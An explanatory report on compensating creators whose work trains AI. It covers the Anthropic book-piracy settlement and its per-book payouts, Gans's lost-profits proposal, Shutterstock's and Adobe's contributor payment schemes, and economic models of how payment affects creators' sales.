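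Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, argues that sites that rely on user contributions will probably survive. In his economic model, people contribute because they want a useful public resource, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. Once AI can supply similar contributions, people have more reason to make the ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. On a programming site, people might leave routine questions to the AI and answer the hard ones. The economic model also implies that a platform gets less for its money if it pays people to contribute. These findings apply best to volunteers, since an illustrator who works for a living has different reasons to stop contributing.

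### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish between the stock of existing works and the flow of new ones. A photographer who receives $100 for pictures she took in 2015 cannot go back and take more, but paying for new pictures can increase their number if creators respond to money. Peukert therefore argues that copyright's economic purpose is "not to provide insurance for revenue streams from existing works", and that compensation should reward future creation. He would do this through a licence fixed by law.

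Historical evidence partly supports the distinction. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Later British and American laws that lengthened existing copyrights raised prices and produced little or no extra work. There is also some evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, although many also create for other reasons.

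The faster old material loses its value, the more AI developers need new material. Peukert reports that in one experiment a news recommendation system became useless after a day and a half without fresh data on its readers' clicks. He estimates that training data for language models loses half its value in three to five years, and he uses a rate of 1.5 percent a month. If Unsplash's 6 million pictures lost value at that rate, photographers would have to add 90,000 a month to make up for it. They were adding about 1.4 percent a month, or 84,000. If all of them had cut back by 40 percent, the site would have received about 50,000 a month.

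The argument that developers need a steady flow of new work, however, is much stronger for a local news site than for a landscape photographer, whose old pictures may serve developers nearly as well as new ones.

The studies also measure what people publish on a particular site, which may differ from what they create. Esade reports no significant change in the Unsplash photographers' activity on Instagram, and Lin concludes that DeviantArt's artists kept producing as much as before. A developer that can train on Instagram may therefore have lost little. Developers can also get less new material even when people create as much as ever. Cooper and colleagues point out that publishers are putting new material behind paywalls or selling it exclusively to a few large AI companies.

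Photographers in the 25,000-picture dataset could find out that their work was in it, but most creators don't know whether a developer has copied theirs. Peukert estimates that about 2 percent of rightsholders in the LAION data have opted out. People who never learn that their work was copied won't publish less because of it, so the 40 percent drop on Unsplash is probably larger than the drop across the web as a whole.

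The stock of existing work and the flow of new work are partly linked, because many creators live on the income from old work while they make something new. Creators may also judge how developers will treat their next picture by how developers treated the last one. A payment for past copying could then encourage new work if creators took it as a sign that they would be paid again.

### Paying for past use as a matter of fairness

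The argument that payment encourages photographers to make more pictures doesn't apply to one who retired after developers had copied her life's work. Many people would say that the developers still owe her something, just as a householder owes a plumber for a finished job even if the plumber never takes another. On this view, it doesn't matter whether uploads to Unsplash fell by 40 percent or rose.

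Paying only for future supply would also be awkward for people still working, because an illustrator who would keep drawing for free needs no incentive and so would get less than a colleague who threatens to stop.

Photographers seem to value copyright for more than its incentives. For *Existential Copyright and Professional Photography*, Silbey, Subotnik and DiCola (2019) interviewed 32 photographers in depth about how copyright works in their creative and business lives, and concluded that scholars should consider a wider range of justifications for intellectual property. The interviews suggest that a policy aimed only at future output would miss part of what photographers care about, though they don't establish that AI developers owe anyone money.

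The plumber, however, agreed to do a job for a price. Defenders of free training reply that people have always learned from pictures without paying for the lesson. But an art student doesn't copy billions of pictures to sell a service that competes with the people who made them. The claim to payment is also weaker for Unsplash's photographers, who had already allowed commercial reuse, than for DeviantArt's members, who had only put their work on display.

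In the earlier example with invented numbers, withdrawing a single picture cost the developer 43 cents, while all the pictures taken together were worth an average of $8 each. Someone who accepts the debt still has to decide which of those amounts the developer should pay, and fairness alone doesn't settle that.

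## The Anthropic book settlement

In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. American copyright law lets courts award a fixed sum for each work copied, and the two sides bargained with those sums in mind, so nobody had to work out what any book had contributed to a model or how much its author had lost. The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), a statement from one of the authors' two law firms.

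### The ruling on pirated books

Three American writers, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate libraries, mainly Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

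In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. But he ruled that fair use did not cover building a permanent library of pirated copies, so Anthropic still faced a trial over the downloads (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Bruni (2026) notes in *Training on Trial* that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* treated pirated books differently.

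Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it without owing the authors anything, and authors earn no royalties on second-hand sales. At an assumed $10 a copy, the 482,460 books covered by the settlement would have cost $4.8 million. Other developers can avoid a bill like Anthropic's by doing this if other judges agree with Alsup. His ruling does not bind other courts because he is a trial judge, and the case settled before an appeal court reviewed it.

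### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

A copyright owner who sues normally has to prove how much money she lost or how much the infringer gained from her work. A novelist would struggle to show that she lost more than one sale because Anthropic downloaded her book. US law lets her seek statutory damages instead, which require no proof of loss. The court chooses an amount for each work within a range set by Congress, usually $750 to $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had good reason to think the copying was lawful.

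In July 2025 Alsup made the case a class action, letting the three writers sue on behalf of everyone whose books met certain conditions. If the court had then awarded the same amount for every book, the total would have been large.

| Award per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million |
| $750 | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement, before deductions) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
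| $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic could have found a $1.5 billion settlement reasonable even if it thought the worst outcome was unlikely. A 2 percent chance of the highest award amounts to an expected loss of $1.45 billion.

The authors had reasons to settle too. They might have lost at trial, and Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to overturn the decision to allow a class action. If it had succeeded, most authors would have had to sue alone, at a cost far above the likely award for one book. The two sides agreed terms in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who later took over the case, approved them on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) points out that $3,000 a book is four times the $750 minimum award, which is also the most common award in copyright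 cases.

### Which books counted

The 482,460 books on the settlement's list correspond to about 7 percent of the files that Anthropic downloaded. Each book had to meet four conditions:

- It was in the version of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded.
- It had an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's product code.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
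- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of first publication.

Many of the 7 million files were duplicates. For the remaining books, the copyright registration requirement was probably the biggest obstacle to inclusion in the settlement. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reports that the requirement shut out large numbers of authors and pirated works.

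*Zombie Copyright* (Lessig, 2026) traces automatic copyright in the United States to a 1976 law. Congress still kept registration as a condition for statutory damages. To claim them, an owner generally has to register before the infringement begins or within three months of publication. An unregistered author therefore has the same copyright as a registered one but lacks access to the statutory damages that made Anthropic pay.

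Authors often leave registration to their publishers, and can lose money if a publisher fails to do it. Writer Beware quotes an author whose publisher had registered two of the author's pirated books but not the other three. The author puts the loss on those three at $4,500, counting half of the estimated $3,000 for each book.

Blog posts and online portfolios of drawings didn't qualify because they have no ISBN or ASIN, and few are registered with the US Copyright Office anyway. An illustrator could be paid only if she owned part of the copyright in a book on the list. Most foreign authors missed out unless an American publisher had registered their books, because their own countries don't require registration and they had no particular reason to register in the United States. The judge refused all requests to change the list or the conditions for joining it, including those from the Italian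 publishers Newton Compton and TEA.

The strongest objections came from people the settlement left out, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The judge declined to consider those objections because only members of a class may object to its settlement. People outside the class can still sue Anthropic themselves, but without statutory damages, an author would have to prove her losses from a pirated download or Anthropic's profits from it, and either might be too small to pay for a lawyer.

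The list also contains no web pages, so a blogger would receive nothing from the settlement even if Anthropic had copied her entire archive with a crawler and she had registered every post.

### From the fund to a payment for each book

The authors' lawyers first suggested a fee of 20 percent of the fund and later asked for 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million. That was nearly seven times what they would have earned at their hourly rates, according to *Federal Court Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen. Martínez-Olguín found this excessive and awarded $101.6 million, which is 3.75 times the hourly figure and 6.8 percent of the fund. She also cut the extra payments to the three writers who had brought the case, from $50,000 each to $15,000 each.

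Writer Beware reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who worked out what remained after the order.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Payments to the three writers | −$45,000 |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377,538,692 |
| For each of 440,490 claimed books | about $3,127 |

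Interest on the fund will add a little to this. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* had estimated $2,931.62 a book, also before interest, based on the amounts the lawyers requested. The judge's cuts to those requests therefore added about $196 a book.

Each book earns more when fewer are claimed, because unclaimed money goes to the other claimants. In March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, copyright owners had claimed 264,809 books, and each would have earned about $4,876. By the final count, owners had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3 percent of the list. The Authors Guild puts the usual claim rate in class actions at around 10 percent.

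The administrator, a company that runs such settlements, had unusually good information for finding the owners. It collected contact details from more than 170 publishers, several authors' organisations, the Copyright Office and the American agency that issues ISBNs, then sent notices about nearly every book on the list. A book counted as claimed if any one of its owners filed a claim, and publishers with thousands of titles had an obvious reason to file.

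The company expected its work to cost about $15 million, or $31 for each listed book. That is about 1 percent of a $3,127 payment, but about 180 times the 17 cents that each image would receive in the earlier example of a $1 billion payment for LAION-5B. Most owners of web pictures also have no publisher to file claims for them.

### Whether the payments went out

Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement in four instalments. The first three, due by late September 2026, came to $1.05 billion, or 70 percent of the total, so the administrator planned to pay about 70 percent of each award first. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for these payments.

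The payments started that week. Each undisputed book earned $2,203.56, and Milan confirmed that she had received her money, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a 26 November report in *The Verge*. At least three parties had filed notices of appeal in August, two of them law firms that wanted a share of the fees, but the appeals did not stop the first round of payments.

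Anthropic originally had until September 2027 to pay the remaining 30 percent, or $450 million, but its stock-market listing on 19 November made the money due within 30 days, as Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) explains.

### How authors and publishers divide the money

Self-published authors who own all the rights keep the whole payment, as do authors whose rights have returned to them after their publishing contracts ended. For most other books, the standard arrangement splits the payment equally between publisher and author, and co-authors share the author's half equally. The table uses the estimate of $3,127 and excludes interest. The 15 percent in its last row is a hypothetical figure for a textbook contract.

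| Author's position | First payment | Whole award |
|---|---|---|
| Owns all the rights | $2,203.56 | $3,127 |
| Splits equally with a publisher | $1,101.78 | $1,564 |
| One of two co-authors with a publisher | $550.89 | $782 |
| Textbook author with a 15 percent share | $330.53 | $469 |

Writer Beware describes the equal split as somewhat arbitrary. It follows a common clause in publishing contracts under which authors and publishers share whatever they recover from copyright suits. Many authors resent it because they think piracy and AI training hurt them more than they hurt publishers. The British publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and would receive about $21 million if it got $1,500 for each. But half is a far larger share than the royalty authors normally earn on a book's price. Publishers also supplied much of the contact information, so some authors may be getting money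 they would otherwise never have heard about. A few publishers are giving up their share. Faisal reports that Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, is giving about $1.2 million to the people who wrote roughly 400 books that it owns outright.

The standard equal split is not available for educational works, probably because textbook contracts vary too much for a single rule. Each claimant must state in good faith what share the contract gives them. A textbook author whose contract doesn't mention lawsuits may have to argue with her publisher about whether her share should follow the royalty rate or some other clause. Claimants for other books can also follow their contracts instead of the equal split.

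If the claimed shares don't match, the administrator first tries to get the owners to agree. If that fails, the case goes to Theodore Cheng, a neutral "special master" appointed by the court, whose decision nobody can appeal. A disputed book is moved from the current round of payments to a later one. On 13 November the administrator told claimants they would be paid unless another rightsholder objected to a book by 20 November. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the message emphasized disputes so much that authors who agreed might think they also had to reply.

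One owner can therefore delay the other's money. A late payment on one of its 14,087 titles matters little to Bloomsbury, but an author with a single book on the list has to wait for her whole payment. Faisal adds that, according to the Authors Guild, many publishers are still disputing authors' shares of out-of-print books. An author in such a dispute may have to find an old contract, or a letter returning her rights, before she can collect the full amount.

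### What the settlement allows Anthropic to do

In return for the money, rightsholders gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying to train its models. They kept any claims about what Claude produces and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and received no licence for future training. If it buys the same books and trains on them again, it will need permission or another successful fair use defence.

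The settlement's $3,000 a book is better understood as the price of ending a piracy lawsuit than as what Faisal calls the first court-recognised value for AI training data. The settlement paid the same amount for every listed book, whether bestseller or little-read monograph, and that amount would probably have been very different if Congress had set different statutory damages.

A comparison with HarperCollins's three-year licence supports this reading. That licence earned $5,000 a title, half of it for the author. Anthropic paid $3,109 for each listed book before deductions, and an author who shares equally with a publisher gets about $1,564. Spread across all 7 million pirated files, the settlement comes to about $214 a file. Anthropic therefore paid less per book for breaking the law than it would have paid under the best-known licence, although HarperCollins's buyer may go on using the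 books.

Some owners thought they could do better in court. The administrator received 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 books. By July about 100 authors and publishers who had left were suing on their own. They gave up a fairly certain $3,127 a book for a chance at up to $150,000, and they risk getting nothing.

### Gans's proposal to pay for proven losses

The economist Joshua Gans would abolish statutory damages for copies made in training and make AI companies pay for the harm they actually cause. He published the plan on 28 October 2026 in "Permission to Learn", an essay in the *Network Law Review*. As *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the plan, developers could train on any work without asking, and creators could not stop them. Once a model was in use, a creator whose losses exceeded some threshold could claim her lost profits, meaning what she would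 have earned had the AI never existed minus what she did earn.

The economic argument comes from *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), which assumes that training sets contain too many works for developers to negotiate with every owner. If copyright covers training, developers must do without the works, even when using them would harm nobody. If it doesn't, developers use the works no matter how much this harms creators, and creators who expect to be harmed invest less in new works. Gans finds that deciding who owes what only after the harm is known can be better for society than either rule.

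Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on 100 novels is worth $1 million to a developer, and that the resulting model costs two of the novelists $50,000 each. If a licence for each novel takes $15,000 to negotiate, the developer would have to spend $1.5 million, so it would not use the novels. If training is free, the developer gains $1 million and the two novelists lose a total of $100,000. Under Gans's rule, the developer compensates both novelists in full and still gains $900,000.

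For a creator who can prove her case, a claim for lost earnings could be worth far more than a licence fee. An illustrator who would have earned $40,000 in a year without AI, but earns only $25,000, could claim $15,000, while her share of a fund for training images might be $17. Unlike a fee for her own pictures, the claim would also cover commissions she lost to an image generator trained mostly on other people's pictures.

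But she would have to show what clients would have paid her if AI did not exist. They may have left because of a recession, a change in taste or a cheaper human rival. If several companies sell image generators, each can also argue that her clients would have used another company's product.

Brinsa mainly objects that small creators cannot afford to prove all this. If the illustrator has an even chance of winning her $15,000, the claim is worth $7,500 to her on average, and she should drop it if lawyers and expert witnesses would cost more. Gans concedes that claims are expensive and that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed." He avoids the problem in his mathematical model by assuming that everyone can see each creator's losses once the AI is in use.

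The threshold would exclude more people. If it were $5,000, 100,000 illustrators who had each lost $4,000 would receive nothing, although together they had lost $400 million. Gans defends a threshold because it keeps administrative costs down. Brinsa replies that the plan works only if valid claims get paid, since creators are supposed to keep investing because they know they will be compensated, and developers to avoid harmful uses because they will have to pay.

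Creators could try to share the cost of proof by suing together, as the authors in *Bartz* did. However, those authors could all seek damages from the same fixed range, while lost profits differ from one illustrator to the next and are much harder to settle in one case. The Copyright Office also has a small-claims board that can award up to $30,000, and creators can use it without a lawyer. Congress would have to give the board power over these new claims, and under the board's current rules an AI company could refuse to take part.

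Gans's compensation scheme would need a new law, but the argument for unpaid training could succeed without one. He has submitted a brief in the combined Manhattan suits against OpenAI that offers his approach as a way to judge market harm under fair use. On 30 October OpenAI quoted it among 20 briefs that supported its defence. Brinsa warns that a court could allow the training and Congress might never create the right to compensation. Creators would then lose their claims over training and could sue only when a model's output copied their work.

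## Revenue pools at Shutterstock and Adobe

Stock-picture agencies can pay photographers for AI training without a lawsuit or proof of lost income. They already license contributors' pictures to customers and pass on part of the price, so they have a contract and a payment account for each photographer. Shutterstock and Adobe have used these accounts to share money from AI among very large numbers of people. Shutterstock says its Contributor Fund has paid hundreds of thousands of artists. But most of the payments contributors have disclosed are small, and neither company publishes enough information for anyone to check them.

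### How Shutterstock divides its data revenue

In July 2021 Shutterstock began selling datasets of pictures on a theme, such as food or road traffic, with their keywords and descriptions. Buyers may use them only to train machine-learning models. Shutterstock relied on a clause in its contributors' terms that lets it develop new products. In January 2023 it added a setting that lets contributors opt out, but only from future datasets.

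Under rules Shutterstock published in October 2024, contributors together receive an average of 20 percent of what customers pay for data licences. Each contributor's share depends on how much of the purchased material is theirs. If a customer pays *V* dollars for a dataset of *N* pictures, a photographer who took *n* of them receives roughly 0.2 × *V* × *n*/*N*. The fund also takes in money from pictures that customers generate with AI and download on Shutterstock's site.

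Suppose a customer pays $1 million for 100 million images and contributors share 20% of it, or $200,000. That is 0.2 cents an image, so a photographer with 1,000 pictures in the dataset gets $2. Even if Shutterstock passed on the whole $1 million, she would get only $10. The size of the dataset matters much more than the percentage. If the customer paid the same price for only 1 million images, her 1,000 pictures would earn $200 at the same 20% share.

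In 2023, Robert Kneschke, the German photographer who sued LAION, asked 58 other photographers how much the fund had paid them and how many pictures were in their portfolios, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million*. The median payment was $0.0069 for each picture in a portfolio, and the mean was $0.0078. At the median rate, a photographer with 1,000 pictures would receive $6.90 per payment. Shutterstock was paying twice a year, so that would be $13.80 a year if the rate stayed the same. Shutterstock says photographers earn at least 10 cents from an ordinary download, so $6.90 equals 69 of the cheapest downloads.

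The best-paid photographer in the survey received $0.0378 a picture, or about $56 for 1,480. Kneschke divided each payment by all of a photographer's pictures, not just those in datasets, so Shutterstock had probably sold a larger share of that portfolio than of the others.

Kneschke multiplied the median payment per image by the 615 million images Shutterstock then held and estimated that the fund had paid out $4.24 million that May. The mean is a better basis for a total and gives $4.8 million, but either figure could be far off if the photographers who responded to him were not typical. He thought the payments were too low to compensate photographers fairly.

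Shutterstock's accounts give a rough idea of how large the pool could be now. Shutterstock (2026) reported revenue of $56.1 million from "Data, Distribution, and Services" in the second quarter of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Shutterstock wants ‘more recurring ways’ to sell AI training data* that this revenue fell to $15.8 million in the third quarter, 76 percent less than a year earlier. If it had all come from data licences, the contributors' 20 percent would have been $11.2 million in the second quarter and $3.2 million in the third. The true amounts must be lower because the category includes other services. Shutterstock's chief executive blamed the fall on uneven timing of data deals, and in December the company opened a platform where AI developers can search and sample its datasets. Smaller, more regular sales could make contributors' payments steadier.

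### What contributors can check

A photographer can't check her payment against the formula because she doesn't know the contract price, the size of the dataset or how many of her pictures it contained. Shutterstock keeps an internal record of the pictures in every dataset, but her earnings page shows only a sum from the fund. If that sum halves, she can't tell whether Shutterstock sold less data, picked fewer of her photographs or put them in a larger dataset. Payments also arrive irregularly because Shutterstock waits until enough money has built up to distribute it.

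Shutterstock could tell each contributor how many of her pictures it had sold without revealing its prices, which it may want to hide from other buyers who could use them to bargain.

Photographers who dislike an agency's terms need a competing agency to move to. When Shutterstock planned to merge with its rival Getty Images, one photographer argued to the British merger inquiry that contributors depend on competition between agencies for fair terms and transparent pricing (*Contributor responses to the interim report*, 2026). The photographer also argued that the inquiry had looked mainly at the effect on customers. The merger did not go ahead.

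### Adobe's yearly bonus

Adobe sells stock pictures through Adobe Stock and also uses them to train Firefly, its family of AI generators. It has paid contributors a Firefly bonus every September since 2023. In *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training*, a post on Adobe's forum about the first bonus, Hayward (2023) told contributors that their agreement already covered the training. Adobe therefore treats the bonus as discretionary and doesn't guarantee it.

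The first bonus counted every image a contributor had ever had on Adobe Stock and the licences sold for those images in the previous year, with more weight on the licences. The second counted all videos, but only photographs and illustrations that Adobe had approved in the past year (Adobe, 2024). A photographer who had stopped uploading could therefore earn nothing from the second bonus for her old photographs, even though Adobe had trained Firefly on them.

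Adobe paid the fourth bonus on 17 September 2026, based on works it had considered for training between June 2025 and June 2026 and on the licences sold for those works in the same twelve months. The announcements give neither the total nor the exact formula, and contributors still can't opt out. In 2024, one contributor asked an Adobe employee on the forum why not and, after getting an answer, promised to move to Shutterstock.

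Adobe's known payments vary widely. In 2024 several contributors reported receiving exactly $1, including one with more than 25,000 AI-generated pictures. In 2025 a contributor commenting on Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025) asked about a payment of $4.88. The highest payment that RedShark News' *Adobe Stock at 10* (2025) found on forums that year was around $400 for 10,000 photographs, or 4 cents each. That is almost three times what Kneschke's median rate for Shutterstock would bring in a year, but the comparison is between Adobe's highest known payment and a typical one from Shutterstock.

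Adobe also pays selected contributors to supply pictures it lacks, through a programme called Missions. This is closer to an ordinary commission, and it pays for new work, as Peukert recommends. It does not pay for pictures already used to train Firefly.

### Dividing by volume or by sales

An agency might have a pool of $1,000 to divide between two photographers. One has uploaded 9,000 pictures, which sold 10 times in the past year, while the other has uploaded 1,000, which sold 90 times. The first photographer gets $900 if the agency divides the pool by number of pictures, but $100 if it divides by sales.

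Volume is easy to count and matches what dataset buyers pay for, a large number of pictures. But someone who uploads 50 nearly identical shots of a lighthouse may get 50 shares for adding little more than a single shot would. AI generators make such images almost free to produce. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) warns that paying by volume may encourage creators to submit AI-generated works in bulk unless the agency can detect them.

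Shutterstock has some protection against this because it pays only for pictures that its staff choose for the datasets it sells. However, since June 2023 it has accepted some material for data licensing that it would reject for its ordinary catalogue. Adobe explicitly counts AI-generated works towards its bonus.

Sales are harder to fake, and Adobe may cancel the bonus of anyone who inflates them. Sales also show which pictures people want. But a clear photograph of a rare beetle may sell once in ten years and still help a model learn what the beetle looks like. Payment based on each work's measured influence on the model would account for this, but it would cost much more.

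A bonus based on licence sales can also shrink just when AI is hurting contributors most. If customers generate pictures with Firefly instead of buying them, contributors sell fewer licences.

### Minimum payouts

Adobe normally doesn't let contributors withdraw less than $25, which matters when payments are this small. For three months after the 2026 bonus, people who had received one could make a single withdrawal of as little as $1. If the contributor with $4.88 missed that period, they would have to wait until other sales brought their balance to $25. One forum volunteer guessed in 2024 that Adobe rounded up bonuses below $1, but another said in 2025 that it didn't pay them.

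Shutterstock lowered its minimum payout to $35 in 2015 (Struck, 2015, *Shutterstock announces changes to Contributor Terms*). If that minimum still applied, a photographer who earned $6.90 from the fund every six months and sold nothing else would need six payments to reach it. Shutterstock's balance sheet for 30 June 2026 shows $98.3 million in royalties owed to contributors. That figure includes royalties of every kind, and the accounts don't show how much was about to be paid out and how much was in balances still too small to withdraw.

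### How payment for data can reduce sales

Shutterstock and Adobe also sell AI-generated pictures that compete with their contributors' work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such a platform. In the model, when the platform has to share its AI revenue with creators, creators earn more but sell less, and some sell nothing.

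The model has one platform and two creators, L and H, whose pictures train the platform's AI. H's pictures are higher quality. The following example takes its values from one of the paper's illustrations, restated in dollars for 1,000 customers.

Each customer wants one picture. Some want exactly the style L makes, others want exactly the style H makes, and the rest have tastes spread evenly between the two. A picture in exactly the style a customer wants is worth $40 to her if L makes it and $70 if H does, and the value falls as the fit gets worse. An AI picture is worth $55 to every customer, because its quality is the average of L's and H's and each customer can ask for exactly the style she wants.

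The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Staying on the platform costs L about $516 and H about $902, for instance in work on their portfolios. A creator who can't cover this cost leaves and takes her training data with her. Before costs, a creator earns:

- without payment for data: *α* × *D* × *P*
- with payment for data: *α* × (*D* × *P* + ½ × *D*ₐᵢ × *P*ₐᵢ)

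Here *P* is the price of a creator's picture and *D* is the number of customers who buy it. *P*ₐᵢ and *D*ₐᵢ are the price and sales of AI pictures, and *α* is the creators' share of revenue, 30 percent in this example. The ½ appears because L and H split the AI money equally.

| | Without payment for data | With payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
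| Customers who buy from L | 49 | 0 |
| Customers who buy from H | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who buy AI pictures | 602 | 925 |
| L's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| H's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Consumer surplus | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total surplus | $51,900 | $54,400 |

When the platform doesn't pay for data, it keeps the full $55 from an AI picture but only $24.57 from a creator's picture, so it would prefer that everyone buy AI pictures. But if L made no sales, she would leave and the AI would lose her data. The platform therefore keeps the creators' price low enough for L to make 49 sales, and her 30 percent of that revenue is the $516 she needs to stay.

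When creators are paid for their data, L gets about $7,600 of the AI revenue. She stays even if nobody buys her pictures, so the platform no longer has to leave her any customers. It raises the creators' price to $62.50, and only 75 customers, whose tastes are very close to H's style, still pay it. The AI is no better or cheaper than before.

Both creators end up better off. Customers lose nearly all their consumer surplus, the amount by which a picture's value to them exceeds its price. H's remaining customers pay much more, and buyers of the AI picture pay exactly what it is worth to them. Total surplus, the combined gains of the creators, the platform and the customers, rises by about 5 percent because more people get a picture that fits their taste exactly.

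In this example, paying would reduce the platform's profit by about $4,000, so it would pay only if the law required it. If creators' costs of staying doubled, however, the platform would have to leave L so many sales that its profit without paying would drop to about $35,300. It would then choose to pay, because its profit with payment would still be $38,900.

The gap widens as the AI improves. Without payment for data, the creators' sales and income stay the same, and the platform takes the whole gain. With payment, their sales keep falling while their income rises. Once an AI picture is worth $70, as much as H's best picture, neither creator sells anything, and each receives $10,500 before costs.

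### Which assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on assuming that creators take their training data with them when they leave. Leaving can't undo past training, so the threat of leaving matters only if the platform needs new pictures or has to renew its licences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights would have less reason to protect creators' sales even when it paid them nothing. Payment would then account for less of the lost sales. Shutterstock's contributors fall between these two cases because they can withhold their pictures from future datasets but can't withdraw them from past ones.

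The model also has only two creators, and the AI depends heavily on each. A real agency would lose almost nothing if one photographer left, so it has no reason to protect her sales unless many photographers might leave together or contribute less, as Unsplash's did.

The creators' large gains come from a generous share of AI revenue. With the same prices and sales as in the table, L would cover her costs even if the creators' pool were about 2 percent of AI revenue instead of 30 percent. A small pool could keep her on the platform with no sales and almost no profit. Luo and colleagues use the same percentage for picture sales and AI revenue, and leave separate rates to future research.

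Adobe fits the model better than Shutterstock's data business because Adobe sells both photographers' pictures and its own AI. When Shutterstock sells a dataset to an outside developer, it doesn't control the price of the pictures the developer's AI makes. Shutterstock's paid downloads were 12 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but its accounts don't show how many customers had switched to AI. The company attributes the fall in its picture revenue mainly to trouble finding new customers.

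Luo and colleagues also consider customers who find it hard to get what they want from the AI. In the example, L would start selling again only if prompting took each customer more than about $36 worth of effort, which is a lot for a picture worth $55.

Dividing the pool by quality instead of equally doesn't bring L's sales back. If each creator's work improves the AI in proportion to its quality, prices and sales stay the same, but L's payment falls from about $7,600 to $5,550, and the difference goes to H. L may leave if her pictures help the AI less than their quality suggests. In the example, her payment no longer covers her costs once her pictures, relative to their quality, are only about a tenth as useful for training as H's. An equal split would keep her on the platform no matter how little her pictures helped.

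### Paying for works that sell

Chaimanowong proposes to pay creators according to the ordinary revenue their works earn. In this model, each creator on a content platform either makes a work by hand, at a cost, or generates one with AI for free. The AI produces too much in some styles and too little in others. For example, someone who wants a picture of a Shiba Inu with a tennis ball may find mostly other breeds. Each work in a crowded style earns less because the works compete for the same customers.

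The platform pays the same flat sum for every work whose ordinary revenue reaches a threshold, so it doesn't need to know who used AI. Most AI works are in crowded styles and miss the threshold, while a handmade work in a neglected style can reach it. An AI work that reaches the threshold also receives the payment.

Suppose customers are divided equally between two styles, but the AI makes 90 percent of its works in the first. With the other values from Chaimanowong's simple example, 86 percent of all works end up in the first style if the platform pays nothing. The platform could instead offer 79 percent of the cost of a handmade work to anyone whose work earns at least 1.2 times that cost. The first style's share would then drop to 65 percent, and the platform's revenue would rise by about 7 percent.

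The platform may still lose money on these payments. Chaimanowong finds that compensation can increase a platform's profit, and puts typical commissions at 30 to 45 percent. But even at a 45 percent commission, the payments in this example would cost the platform about five times the extra revenue they brought in.

Paying only creators whose work sells could also change the outcome in Luo and colleagues' model. L would lose her payment once her sales reached zero, so the platform would again have to leave her some customers to keep her data. Adobe's bonus depends partly on sales and could have a similar effect if it were large enough to influence who stays. But a photographer whose customers have already switched to AI would get nothing under this rule, even if her pictures helped train it.

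## Charging AI companies for crawling and for use in answers

A blogger or local newspaper with its own website can decide which crawlers may fetch its pages, but it has no stock agency to sell its work and pass on a share. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects pages for more than a fifth of the web, has been trying since 2025 to help sites earn money by controlling crawler access. Other organisations have written a standard licence file for websites or promised publishers a share of revenue when an AI system uses their pages in an answer. A small site can now block most AI crawlers that identify themselves and offer to let them in for a price, but finding AI companies that will pay has been much harder.

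### Visitors in exchange for crawling

For nearly 30 years, search engines crawled sites and in return sent them visitors, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. In *Making AI search smarter*, a Cloudflare blog post from July 2026, Conroy argues that AI answers break this exchange. He cites a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15 percent of those that didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, which people can sometimes answer from the results page even without a summary, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

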